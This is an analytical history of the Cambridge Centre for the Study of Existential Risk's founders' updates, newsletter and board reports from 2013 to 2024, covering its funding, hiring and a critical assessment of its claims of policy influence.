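# The newsletters and periodic reports of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2013 to 2024

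## The centre, its newsletter and its reports

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) study how civilisation might collapse or humanity die out, and how to make either less likely. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page. Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn had co-founded the internet telephone company Skype.

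CSER uses the term "existential risk" to cover both human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, which people could survive. Its research reflects this broad definition. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* for the winter of 2019–20 lists a paper on the decline of the Roman Empire alongside one on how openly AI researchers should publish. The related term "global catastrophic risk" means a risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would survive it. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to the UK Parliament on CSER's behalf, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues used "extreme risk" to cover both.

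From 2013, the centre reported on its work to several outside audiences in several formats. These documents are the closest thing to a running history of CSER in its own words, but they are also publicity, and the series has gaps.

### Who wrote what, and for whom

The earliest documents are the founders' updates, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, posted on online forums between 2013 and 2016 to report progress on hiring and fundraising. Three of them are on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of the forum's readers were possible donors or job applicants, so the audience was friendly and had a practical interest in the news.

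CSER sent its email newsletter through the mailing service Mailchimp to anyone who signed up. It described the newsletter as "short monthly updates" and advertised it repeatedly in its reports. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Newsletter June 2020* (2020) consists of eight brief items, most of them a sentence or two with a link to something longer. Six concern CSER's own work and the last two come from partner organisations. A reader who wants to know what a paper argued or what a meeting achieved has to follow the link.

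Board reports are much longer than the newsletters. CSER wrote them for its management board, which the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta chaired in 2019, and then released what it called "a public version". It did not say in these versions what, if anything, it had removed. The reports of 2018 and early 2019 follow a fixed order: an overview, then policy, academic and public engagement, recruitment, workshops, coming events and publications, many with full abstracts. From September 2019 the reports no longer mention the board at the start, but they keep most of the headings.

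Haydn Belfield, CSER's academic project manager, also posted these reports on the EA Forum, where readers could question the staff in public but seldom did. The three founders' updates, five board reports and one newsletter on the EA Forum's list drew 23 comments, 16 of them on a single post. The only real questioning in the series came under CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* of May 2019, where a reader asked what biodiversity had to do with existential risk, and both Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied at some length.

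The fourth kind of document is a short monthly list of papers relevant to existential risk, which hardly concerns CSER's own activities. CSER published the list from early 2020, drawing on the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a tool that uses machine learning to find such papers. TERRA is meant to ease the heavy reading that a systematic review requires. Researchers doing such a review try to gather all the relevant studies on a question, and someone has to screen the title and abstract of every candidate. Gorm Shackelford led the team that built TERRA, as CSER's *12 publications update our research* explains. The team shared the reading among many people and automated part of it. In the first ten months, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts, or about 196 each.

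TERRA keeps two bibliographies. People curate the first, and CSER describes the second as holding papers that the model predicts to be relevant but that no human has yet assessed. It isn't clear which of the two supplied the monthly list. CSER first called the list a selection of new additions to the bibliography, which suggests that somebody chose them, but in the June 2020 newsletter it mentioned only the model's predictions. The list had eleven papers in June 2020, seven that October and eight in November. TERRA also had a mailing list separate from the newsletter.

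The last source is the news index on cser.ac.uk, a list of dated headlines, most of them labelled "CSER news" or "Media coverage". It gives little detail about what each item contained, but the dates show when reports went online. For the period after 2022, when the reports had stopped, the headlines also show what the centre was announcing.

### What survives

The publication dates here come from the EA Forum's list and CSER's news index. The delay is the number of days from the end of the last month covered to publication.

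| Document | Period or subject | Published | Delay | Where it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' update | Setting up the centre | 12 August 2013 | – | EA Forum |
| Founders' update | New posts and recent hires | 5 October 2015 | – | EA Forum |
| Founders' update | General progress | 31 August 2016 | – | EA Forum |
| Board report | May–October 2018 | 30 November 2018 | 30 days | EA Forum |
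| Board report | November 2018–April 2019 | 1 May 2019 | 1 day | EA Forum; cser.ac.uk |
| Board report | April–September 2019 | 30 September 2019 | None | EA Forum |
| Board report | October 2019–January 2020 | 8 April 2020 | 68 days | EA Forum; summary on cser.ac.uk |
| Email newsletter | June 2020 | 2 July 2020 (as a Forum post) | 2 days | EA Forum |
| Board report | May–September 2020 | 2 December 2020 | 63 days | EA Forum; summary on cser.ac.uk |
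| Board report | September–December 2021 | 13 December 2021 | Before the period ended | Headline in the news index |
| Board report | May–September 2021 | 11 January 2022 | 103 days | Summary and PDF link on cser.ac.uk |
| Board report | January–March 2022 | 30 June 2022 | 91 days | Summary and PDF link on cser.ac.uk |
| Board report | April–August 2022 | Undated, probably autumn 2022 | Unknown | Summary on cser.ac.uk |

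The newsletter is the least well preserved of these publications. It already had thousands of subscribers in October 2016. If CSER kept to its monthly schedule from then until September 2020, it sent about 48 issues, but only the June 2020 issue can be read today. That issue survives because Belfield copied it to the EA Forum with a link to the Mailchimp original. A search for Mailchimp copies of the other issues found none. The menu of CSER's website lists "Newsletters" and "Reports", so the centre may well hold a fuller run than the one in circulation.

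This loss matters, even though each issue is short, because a monthly email records what an organisation thought worth announcing at the time, including plans that later came to nothing. A report written several months later can leave those plans out. With only one issue available, nobody can follow a project from its first announcement to its result through the newsletter alone.

The first long gap in the reports and updates runs from September 2016 to about the end of 2017. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* for May to October 2018 refers to a board report of May 2018. If that report also covered six months, its coverage began around November 2017, and no update or report has been found for the year before. CSER launched a new website in August 2017. It may have lost some older pages in the move, though this is a guess.

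The record is less clear for early 2020. In its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020), which covers May onwards, CSER wrote that its previous report had covered January to May 2020. The EA Forum's list has no such report. Perhaps CSER misdescribed the report it had published in April, which stopped at January, or another report existed but was never posted to the Forum. No surviving board report covers February to April 2020, the first months of the pandemic, when the centre presumably had much to report.

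There is also no known report for October 2020 to April 2021. CSER's index for the summer of 2021 lists no periodic report, but one may have appeared in the spring.

The series seems to end with the report on April to August 2022. That report is undated, but it is missing from CSER's index up to 28 September 2022 and from 17 November onwards, so CSER most likely posted it in the seven weeks between. No later report appears in the index for that winter, or in CSER's headlines for August to November 2023 and late January to May 2024, where CSER announced grants, papers and talks one by one. A report from spring 2023 would fall outside those periods. Still, CSER had put out three reports in the year to September 2022, and it had apparently stopped producing them or stopped announcing them.

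The reports took longer to appear in the years before they stopped. Up to September 2019, CSER published each one within about a month of the end of the period it covered, sometimes on the last day. The next took ten weeks. Staff noted in CSER's *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020) that they had written it in February, before many of the changes that Covid-19 forced. The later reports include no such explanation. The report on May to September 2021 (CSER, 2022) appeared on 11 January 2022, more than three months after the period ended, and the report on January to March (CSER, 2022) appeared on 30 June, so supporters who relied on the reports were reading about winter lectures in midsummer. The newsletter would have carried the same news sooner, but the issues from these years are missing.

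According to the index, the report on September to December 2021 came out four weeks before the report on the preceding months. Its dates may only record when someone uploaded each page.

The periods also overlap. September 2021 falls in two reports, and so does April 2019. Two workshops from early April 2019, one on ethics in mathematics and one on building trust in AI development, appear both in that spring's report and in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* for April to September, so adding up the listed events would count them twice. The titles are also an imprecise guide to the dates covered. The period of the December 2020 "Four Month Report" is June to September in its Forum headline but May to September in its text.

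### How many people read it

CSER had 4,863 newsletter subscribers in October 2016, 6,602 in spring 2019 and 6,942 by September 2019. The following report gave the number as "7,000+". The latest figure, from the report on May to September 2020, is 7,615, about 57 per cent more than in October 2016. The web summaries of 2021 and 2022 give no subscriber count.

The newsletter gained about fifty or sixty subscribers a month, a steady rate, but other channels grew faster. CSER had 778 Twitter followers in December 2016 and 6,343 in spring 2019, still slightly fewer than its newsletter subscribers. By September 2019 it had 7,842, and Twitter had overtaken the newsletter as the centre's largest list of followers. A year later it had 10,450.

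I would not lean hard on any of these numbers.

CSER reported how many subscribers it had but not how many opened the emails. Its website counts also cover different periods, 90 days in one report and two months in the next. In its report on May to September 2020, the centre wrote that it was reaching "more and more people". Its follower and subscriber numbers had risen, but it counted 9,347 website visitors over two months, almost a quarter fewer than the equivalent total of 12,202 in the winter report.

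The documents fall into three groups because CSER changed its form of reporting twice. In the founders' updates of 2013 to 2016, the executive director wrote to forum readers about a centre still looking for money and staff. The board reports of 2018 and 2019 are long, prompt and regular, and they describe policy work in enough detail to check some of the claims. From 2020 to 2024, the reports on CSER's own site shrank to a few bullet points, came out late and then stopped, so much of the remaining information for those years has to come from the June 2020 newsletter and the news index.

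## Failed bids, first grants and first hires: the updates of 2013 to 2016

Price, Rees and Tallinn announced CSER in November 2012, before it had a physical centre or long-term funding. The following August, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told supporters what had happened since, in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013). He was then CSER's acting manager, and CSER was buying a fraction of his time from his main employer, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford.

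Tallinn was paying for this with a seed donation, the size of which Ó hÉigeartaigh did not give. It covered a lecture series, workshops, publicity and the staff time needed to write grant applications, but research would have to wait for a grant.

The founders' main hope for money was the European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research for the European Union. In January 2013, CSER and FHI had asked it to pay for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price and Rees were to lead it with the economist Partha Dasgupta and FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. By August the bid had passed two rounds, and the council was due to decide at the end of the year. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to be hiring a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded. He thought it might take "a little longer" if the bid failed, and it ended up taking a year longer.

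### Two refusals

Ó hÉigeartaigh had also posted the update on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, where a reader asked how the bid had gone. He replied in January 2014 that it had failed at a very late stage. Reviewers had ranked it very highly, he wrote, but it was "always a long shot" because the team wanted a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. A second application, made to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in autumn 2013, had also failed.

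CSER repeated on its website that the ERC bid was "highly ranked". Only the applicants have described these rankings, and they had good reason to emphasise high marks. A near miss is still believable, because the ERC was evidently willing to fund work on the subject. In August 2015 it gave Bostrom €2 million for a project at FHI on decisions about catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015).

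Another LessWrong reader had asked in 2013 why the founders did not contribute some of their own money or work as volunteers. The reader complained that organisations like the Centre seemed to spend more effort chasing funds than reducing risks, while the best-known work in the field had come from people with no visible funding, including Bostrom.

Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that the founders were already doing both. Tallinn had given the seed money and was helping with the website, which Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a poor use of Tallinn's time. Price and Rees were recruiting advisers and meeting funders, but neither was rich enough to pay for a research centre, and Tallinn was also supporting several similar organisations. The Oxford Martin School had funded Bostrom's work on existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a centre funded by respected academic funders "probably looks more reputable"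 than one funded by its own organisers.

This last argument did much to shape the centre. Price used similar reasoning when he talked to the journalist Sophie Hebden about CSER's advisory board, which included Stephen Hawking. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that the founders deliberately chose very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Seeking respectability slowed the centre, which spent more than two years applying for grants and holding meetings before its first postdoctoral researcher was in post.

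Two more private donors kept CSER running in the meantime. Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, paid for another year of workshops, lectures, outreach and grant-writing. In September 2014 CSER helped to organise a meeting with Germany on existential risk, which led to two workshops on biotechnology and flu research.

In March 2015 the centre opened a monthly seminar series with a debate about experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths, because an accidental release, though unlikely, could kill more than a billion people. Derek Smith, a co-author of the original study, replied that the experiments were essential for judging how dangerous the mutations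 were and whether existing vaccines would work. Yet Hebden wrote that April that the centre "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that people wrongly assumed a university simply hands over money to a centre with famous founders.

### The grants of 2015

By then CSER had started to receive funding. On 22 March 2015, it advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (CSER 2015). *Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER's advert for one of the posts, describes this as a two-year project. CSER did not name the funder in the call. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, posted on LessWrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the expansion to "considerable recent success in grantwriting and fundraising".

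Three projects were ready to start. Dasgupta would supervise one on the ethics of extreme technological risk, including the limits of cost-benefit analysis. The conservation biologist William Sutherland would supervise another on horizon-scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new threats. Robert Doubleday of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy would supervise the third, on responsible innovation. Applicants could also propose a different project in up to 1,500 words.

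The invitation baffled a LessWrong reader called Leplen. The three supervisors were an economist, a conservation biologist and a geographer, and Leplen could not tell what made a field relevant, where the research would appear or who would supervise a newcomer whose discipline nobody at the centre shared. Price replied, through Ó hÉigeartaigh, that CSER wanted people to help design a new subfield and expected them to publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines. On supervision, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the example of a geoengineering project that the funder had turned down. CSER had arranged for a climate specialist in Germany to advise the researcher, who would have spent part of the contract with the specialist's group.

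Ó hÉigeartaigh described the search in June, in a comment under *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (2015), signed "Sean OH and Ryan". He had asked leading university departments and small specialist centres for recommendations, then followed up the names they gave him. The ten best candidates came about equally from people already concerned with existential risk, from ordinary academic advertising and from these specialist networks. He thought everyone hired was new to the field. He mentioned a very heavy workload and "minimal support", and doubted he would have time to recruit so carefully again.

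CSER filled three of the four possible posts. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, arrived from Google in September 2015, and Yang Liu, who worked on logic and decision theory (the study of rational choice), came from Columbia University in October. Bonnie Wintle was to follow in February 2016 from an Australian centre for biosecurity risk analysis. Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached that centre, among others, by following up recommendations.

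The largest grant to CSER itself came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The funder's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the sum as $2,744,668 for the three years from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as director. Within days of the start date, CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised three research posts on the project: one on how to evaluate extreme risks, one on whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing them, and one on responsible innovation. The fourth was for an academic project manager, who would coordinate the research and help to raise money. Ó hÉigeartaigh told forum readers that this was the centre's biggest bottleneck.

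Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to become CSER's full-time executive director. The centre now funded half of Price's time as academic director, while he kept his chair in the philosophy faculty. The directors aimed to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers by the following year.

### A side project larger than the centre

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, made a much bigger award to a separate institution, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which would study the opportunities and dangers of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, put the grant at £10 million over ten years, but the Leverhulme Trust (2016) described it as "up to" that amount for each of its first four research centres.

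CFI grew directly out of CSER, where Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to develop the proposal. Price became director of the new centre too, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. It had branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. In AI, CSER was mainly interested in catastrophe and in machines that might surpass human intelligence. CFI would also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about kinds of intelligence.

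Ó hÉigeartaigh later called CFI a "major side project" that CSER had spun off. CFI's funding was more than five times the size of the Templeton grant and was secure for ten years, compared with three for CSER. Some of the AI work that CSER's supporters cared about most would therefore happen at CFI. The Strategic AI Research Centre, a smaller venture, was a collaboration between Oxford and Cambridge with money from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on risks from advanced technology.

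CSER's own plans for AI moved more slowly. In the December announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher on AI policy in the spring. By the end of August 2016 it had not done so, and he wrote that it "may" recruit someone to work on AI policy or on forecasting progress in AI if it found a suitable candidate.

### Summer 2016: from one researcher to eight

That remark comes from the fullest of the early reports, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). Ó hÉigeartaigh reported there that the centre had gone "from 1 researcher to 8" between September 2015 and August 2016, and that a couple more were to come.

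The names Ó hÉigeartaigh gave do not add up to eight. He listed seven researchers (Avin, Liu, Wintle, Catherine Rhodes, Julius Weitzdörfer, Simon Beard and Adrian Currie) plus Price and himself, which makes nine. The starting figure of one is correct only if it leaves out the two directors, since both were already there when Avin arrived, and on that basis the August total was seven. Tatsuya Amano, an environmental researcher, would have been the eighth, but he was not due until September and Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned him separately.

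Any error here is small, and CSER did grow. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of research, gives start dates for four of the seven: Avin in September 2015, Rhodes in January 2016, Beard in April and Currie in June. So several of them had been at work for only a few months when Ó hÉigeartaigh described their projects. Even with Amano, CSER was short of the nine or ten it had hoped for, though it was about to interview for another post, on biological risk.

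He listed ten current research areas.

| Research area | People named | Results by August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and AI | Liu, Price | Several papers written, one under review |
| Framework for classifying global catastrophic risks | Avin and a group | Paper in preparation |
| Horizon-scanning and ways of combining expert judgement | Wintle, Sutherland | One paper published, one in preparation |
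| Biotechnology governance and biosecurity | Rhodes | Several papers in preparation |
| Population ethics and policy | Beard, Dasgupta | One paper in preparation |
| Extreme risk and the culture of science | Price, Currie | Just begun |
| Disaster law and the governance of risky technologies | Weitzdörfer | None listed |
| Responsible development of risky technologies | Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees | None listed |
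| Milestones in AI | A working group | One paper in progress |
| Climate risk indicators | None | Workshop in preparation |

Six of the ten rest mainly on philosophy, law or the study of governance. Only two are about AI, and one of those is the philosophical work on decision theory. Nobody at CSER was yet working on technical AI safety, the engineering problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged the imbalance and attributed it partly to the centre's leadership and reputation, which had helped it win grants with "a heavy philosophy and social science component". He expected later grants to bring in more scientists. AI was far more prominent in his plans for the coming year, with a place in four of the six additional priorities: technical safety, strategy and policy, autonomous weapons and, possibly, cybersecurity. CSER would pursue the first two with CFI.

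One published paper is little for a first year, but most of the team had just arrived, so it would be unfair to expect much more. The centre was busier with meetings and was preparing seven workshops for the autumn, on subjects from population ethics to gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Ó hÉigeartaigh also reported links with British government departments and first discussions at the United Nations, but he named no decision that these contacts had influenced.

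### Money for research, but not for running a centre

In 2016 the shortage that worried Ó hÉigeartaigh most was of staff for project management, communications, fundraising and administration. Most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire them. It could fund a philosopher to work on cost-benefit analysis for three years, but struggled to pay someone to organise the workshops for that research. Rhodes was combining research on biological risk with project management, and CSER had yet to appoint an administrator. In 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that outside grants would make the centre look more reputable. By 2016 he was explaining the limits of those grants to possible donors and asking for unrestricted money, which CSER could use to put on a workshop at short notice or support a promising doctoral student.

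The other problem was that CSER's funding would end in September 2018 unless it raised more. It had enough for most of its planned activities until mid-2018, but it had already committed all its grant money. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore wanted to slow CSER's expansion and spend the next two years securing money for the period after September 2018.

This warning was also a fundraising appeal, but the records support it. The Templeton grant ran out on 30 September 2018, and CSER guaranteed funds only until the same day in *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, its advert for the post on evaluating risk. Other funders supported the centre after that date, and CSER thanked them in *Fundraising Success*.

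Ó hÉigeartaigh ended the 2016 update with an apology for "not communicating more effectively" with effective altruists over the past year and for missing their main conference. He blamed an exceptionally heavy workload. In 2013 he had promised a newsletter every three months, and in March 2015 a full update "shortly", but by that October he was calling CSER the quietest of the existential risk organisations. The silence was largely due to the staff shortage, as he was doing most of the recruiting, grant-writing and reporting himself. He was about to advertise again for an academic project manager. Haydn Belfield joined the university in January 2017 and held that job when he began posting the board reports.

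## Policy advice and claims of influence: the board reports of 2018 and 2019

By 2018 CSER had enough staff to publish papers, brief officials and run workshops at the same time, and the board reports are largely lists of these activities. Four of them cover November 2017 to September 2019. The earliest, from May 2018, survives only as a summary. The figures in the table are CSER's own totals or, where it gave none, counts from its lists.

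| Period | Publications | Workshops | Public lectures | New staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017–May 2018 | 17 papers, 1 book | 3, plus a conference | 4 | Not stated |
| May–October 2018 | 12 papers, 1 special issue | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| November 2018–April 2019 | 7 papers, 1 book, 1 special issue | 5 listed | None listed | 2 |
| April–September 2019 | 7 papers, 2 books, 1 policy report | 10 | 1 listed | 5 |

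Some of these totals are less reliable than they look. For the summer of 2018, CSER announced twelve papers and, separately, a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen. Its publication list has only nine papers outside the special issue, so the twelve probably include the three that CSER's researchers wrote for the special issue. The seven "academic papers" that CSER announced a year later include a book review and a working paper, and two of the five new staff were part-time research assistants. The apparent fall from seventeen papers to seven may mean little, since the list of the seventeen is missing.

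### A report on misuse and a second conference

CSER devoted its May 2018 summary to publications, events and the attention they had received. Of these publications, CSER's later reports returned most often to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, released that February. The paper examines how criminals, terrorists and rogue states could misuse AI over the following five years, and how to stop them. It recommends that AI developers learn from cybersecurity, think harder about which results to publish openly, build a culture of responsibility and develop technical and legal defences.

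Avin was joint lead author of the report. *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group*, Avin and Belfield's advice to the EU, described it as written "with 26 international experts", but the 26 listed authors include four from CSER: Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Beard. Over the following months Avin presented the work to the UK Cabinet Office, the Dutch Embassy, an American national laboratory and a workshop at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. CSER recorded these audiences, but not whether any of them changed a policy.

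The other main item was the second Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018. According to CSER's *CCCR 2018*, it took up recommendations from the first conference, in 2016, and had support from the Templeton grant. The artist Kathryn Brimblecombe-Fox, who attended, wrote in *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018) that CSER had invited around eighty people. She found the meeting "reassuring" despite its subject because the discussion was open and analytical. CSER later put eleven of the talks online.

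In the same months, Cambridge students whom CSER's researchers had mentored launched the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of members of both Houses of Parliament. The group gave CSER a regular way to put speakers in front of politicians. The centre was also building links with governments abroad. In May 2018 a joint team from CSER and CFI led one of four tracks at the United Nations' AI for Good summit, and in September the two centres ran workshops in Singapore with a unit of the prime minister's office.

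### Who paid after September 2018

Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2016 that CSER's funding would end in September 2018. The centre survived that date, but its board reports are vague about how. In November 2018 CSER listed "continued success in fundraising" among its highlights but named no donor and gave no sum. Readers have to infer the funders from announcements of new posts.

CSER's funding appears to have come from several sources. A Schmidt Sciences project on extreme risks from chronic disease employed Lalitha Sundaram, and Lauren Holt was recruited to support her. The Centre for Endowment Asset Management, at Cambridge's business school, shared the cost of Ellen Quigley's post on responsible investment. In September 2019 CSER announced that the Isaac Newton Trust would fund a post on global justice and the governance of risk until 2023, and that the Grantham Foundation would fund a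 three-year post on population and the environment. The EA Forum's page on CSER also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given the centre more than $200,000 by June 2022.

Templeton money also still supported work at CSER. The foundation was the main funder of a twelve-month post on responsible innovation that CSER filled in 2019. In late 2018, after the Templeton project's original end date, CSER had assigned another newcomer, Luke Kemp, to the project, so either the foundation had extended the grant or CSER had made the money last longer.

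A mix of funders replaced the one dominant grant, so the end of any one grant no longer threatened the whole centre. Most of the new money was still restricted to research on set subjects, which had frustrated Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2016. CSER still managed to hire the administrators he had wanted then. Clare Arnstein joined from the vice-chancellor's office in December 2018, and Beard became academic programme manager the next spring. In April 2019 Catherine Rhodes took over as executive director, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director. CSER did not disclose who paid for the administrative posts.

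### November 2018 to April 2019

CSER made its boldest claims of influence in the report it published on 1 May 2019. The report has eight headings, with policy engagement right after the overview and publications last.

The two new researchers were Quigley and Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI ethics and foresight jointly with CFI. Several visitors had experience of government. Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, would spend about a day a week at CSER. Rumtin Sepasspour, a foreign policy adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, would come for four months to help the researchers develop policy ideas. Olaf Corry, a political scientist from Copenhagen, would study the politics of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight).

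Much of the AI work took the form of meetings. Avin ran workshops with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, on how machine learning might change propaganda. In April he helped lead a two-day meeting on how AI developers can show that they are trustworthy. He also ran "scenario exercises", in which participants explore possible futures for AI. CSER counted over a dozen by spring 2019 and over thirty by September. Some participants came from leading AI labs, but CSER did not name the labs or report anything that participants had learned or done differently.

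CSER's report dates a meeting in Parliament called "Global Pandemics: Is the UK Prepared?" to November 2019, six months after the report appeared. The speakers were Rhodes, Piers Millett of FHI and the epidemiologist David Heymann. CSER almost certainly meant November 2018, the first month the report covers, but the mistake is in both the website and Forum copies. A historian who trusted the date would place a parliamentary warning about pandemics a few weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19.

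### Advice to the UN, the EU and the US

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General set up a panel on digital cooperation, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as its chairs. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, advised it to recommend a UN-based system for governing AI. They suggested three possible parts:

- a coordinating body to tie together existing international rules on AI and prompt new treaties, as the UN Environment Programme has done for the environment
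- an intergovernmental panel to measure and forecast AI progress, with a full assessment every three years
- a UN research organisation to build AI in the public interest

Other groups besides states would have votes, on the model of the International Labour Organization.

Four of the seven authors were at CSER and three at FHI, though CSER named only its own four in its board report. The panel picked the paper as one of five, from over 150 submissions, to highlight at an online "town hall". CSER is the only source for this, but the claim is specific and concerns a public event, and the centre concluded only that the advice "may influence" policymakers. The panel delivered its final report on 10 June, according to EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation*, a page by a European forum on internet policy. CSER did not return to the subject in its next board report, which covers that month. The selection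 is evidence that the panel or its staff thought well of the paper, but it does not show whether they acted on it.

A reader on the EA Forum asked CSER what evidence there was that such advice mattered to a panel, or even to one member. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered some favourable feedback, which the reader found stronger than expected, but he also wrote that open calls for evidence are "noisy processes" and a poor way to influence policy on controversial subjects. CSER's submissions mostly summarised published work and made uncontroversial recommendations. He thought their main value was in making the centre look trustworthy, so that officials could justify longer conversations with it later. He also found it hard to separate the effect of a submission from that of the Cambridge name or of meetings that would have happened anyway.

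This is much more cautious than what CSER wrote about its advice to the EU. The European Commission had asked a group of 52 experts for guidelines on trustworthy AI, and the group invited comments on a draft until 1 February 2019. Avin and Belfield replied with a list of additional methods, most of them from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In its May report, CSER wrote that this "helped influence the EU's Ethics Guidelines, affecting behaviour across Europe".

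The second half of that sentence cannot have been true yet, because the guidelines were voluntary and the group had presented the final version on 8 April, 23 days before CSER published its report.

The first half is harder to judge. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements, with robustness and safety as separate items. Avin and Belfield praised this separation and advised that the two "work best as stand-alone requirements". The group instead cut the ten requirements to seven and merged these two into "technical robustness and safety".

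Elsewhere the final text moved closer to the advice. Avin and Belfield had recommended red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The group had already suggested "adversarial test and bounty hunting" in its draft, and in the final version it explicitly named red teams and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Avin and Belfield had also recommended protecting whistleblowers. The group had asked in its draft checklist whether employees could report problems, and in the final version it called for due protection for whistleblowers.

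Neither idea was unique to CSER. Red teams are standard practice in cybersecurity, and the group had plenty of other advice. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports more than 500 comments on the draft. CSER's more distinctive proposals, such as security features in AI chips and the monitoring of hardware, talent and data, do not appear in the final lists of methods. At most, the comparison supports the claim that Avin and Belfield helped sharpen a few phrases.

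By September CSER had softened its wording, writing that the guidelines "reflected" the advice and were "likely to affect" policy and corporate behaviour. The list of highlights still included "Influencing the EU AI ethics guidelines".

CSER did not claim any result for its advice to the US government. Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting researcher from Tufts University, had written to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, about its review of controls on emerging technologies.

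### Rankings, safety papers and the Dasgupta review

The most surprising claim concerns the influential rankings of business schools. Quigley and a co-author had argued in a report that the rankings relied on old and simple measures, such as graduates' salaries, and gave too little weight to what students learn, and they called for a review. CSER wrote that the pair had launched the report at events in Davos and Shanghai, and that "four days later" the *Financial Times* announced a "complete review of their methodology". Two dozen business leaders had backed the change in a letter to the newspaper.

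Four days is very little time for a newspaper to read a report and decide to overhaul one of its best-known products. The *Financial Times* was probably already considering a review, or the report's authors had spoken to it before publication. Such conversations could have influenced the newspaper, but the dates suggest a direct response to the published report. The newspaper is not known to have credited the report. The quotation is also odd, because a newspaper announcing a review of its own rankings would be unlikely to write "their methodology". CSER may have been quoting someone else's description.

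In its highlights, CSER went further and credited the report with contributing to reviews by "the two leading business school rankers", but did not name the second.

Another highlight was that CSER's workshops had helped to "encourage leading machine learning researchers to produce over 20 AI safety papers". This refers mainly to SafeAI 2019, a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues organised in January at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest conferences. The workshop did feature over twenty papers, and it may well have prompted some of them by giving researchers a deadline and a place to publish, but others would have existed without it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself co-wrote at least one of the papers, with Avin and two others. It surveyed AI characteristics relevant to safety and was shortlisted for best paper.

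CSER also listed the appointment of Partha Dasgupta, the chair of its management board, to lead the British government's review of the economics of biodiversity. The appointment is a matter of public record, but Ó hÉigeartaigh told forum readers that the government had chosen Dasgupta for his own work, so it reflected CSER's connections more than anything the centre had done.

### Readers and reviewers

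Few people outside CSER assessed its work in public, and those who did mostly wrote on the EA Forum. Larks published annual reviews of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and of the charities doing it. In June 2021 Nuño Sempere published "Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations", on groups that put great weight on the far future. According to the EA Forum's list, members gave Sempere's post 192 points and Larks's reviews of 2020 and 2021 155 and 176. CSER's three board reports from 2018 and 2019 received 26, 10 and 14. Although points measure approval rather than accuracy, the gap suggests that the Forum's readers, some of them donors, valued comparisons between organisations more than one organisation's account of itself. A review of alignment research would cover only part of CSER's output, much of which concerned biology, climate, disaster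 law or ethics.

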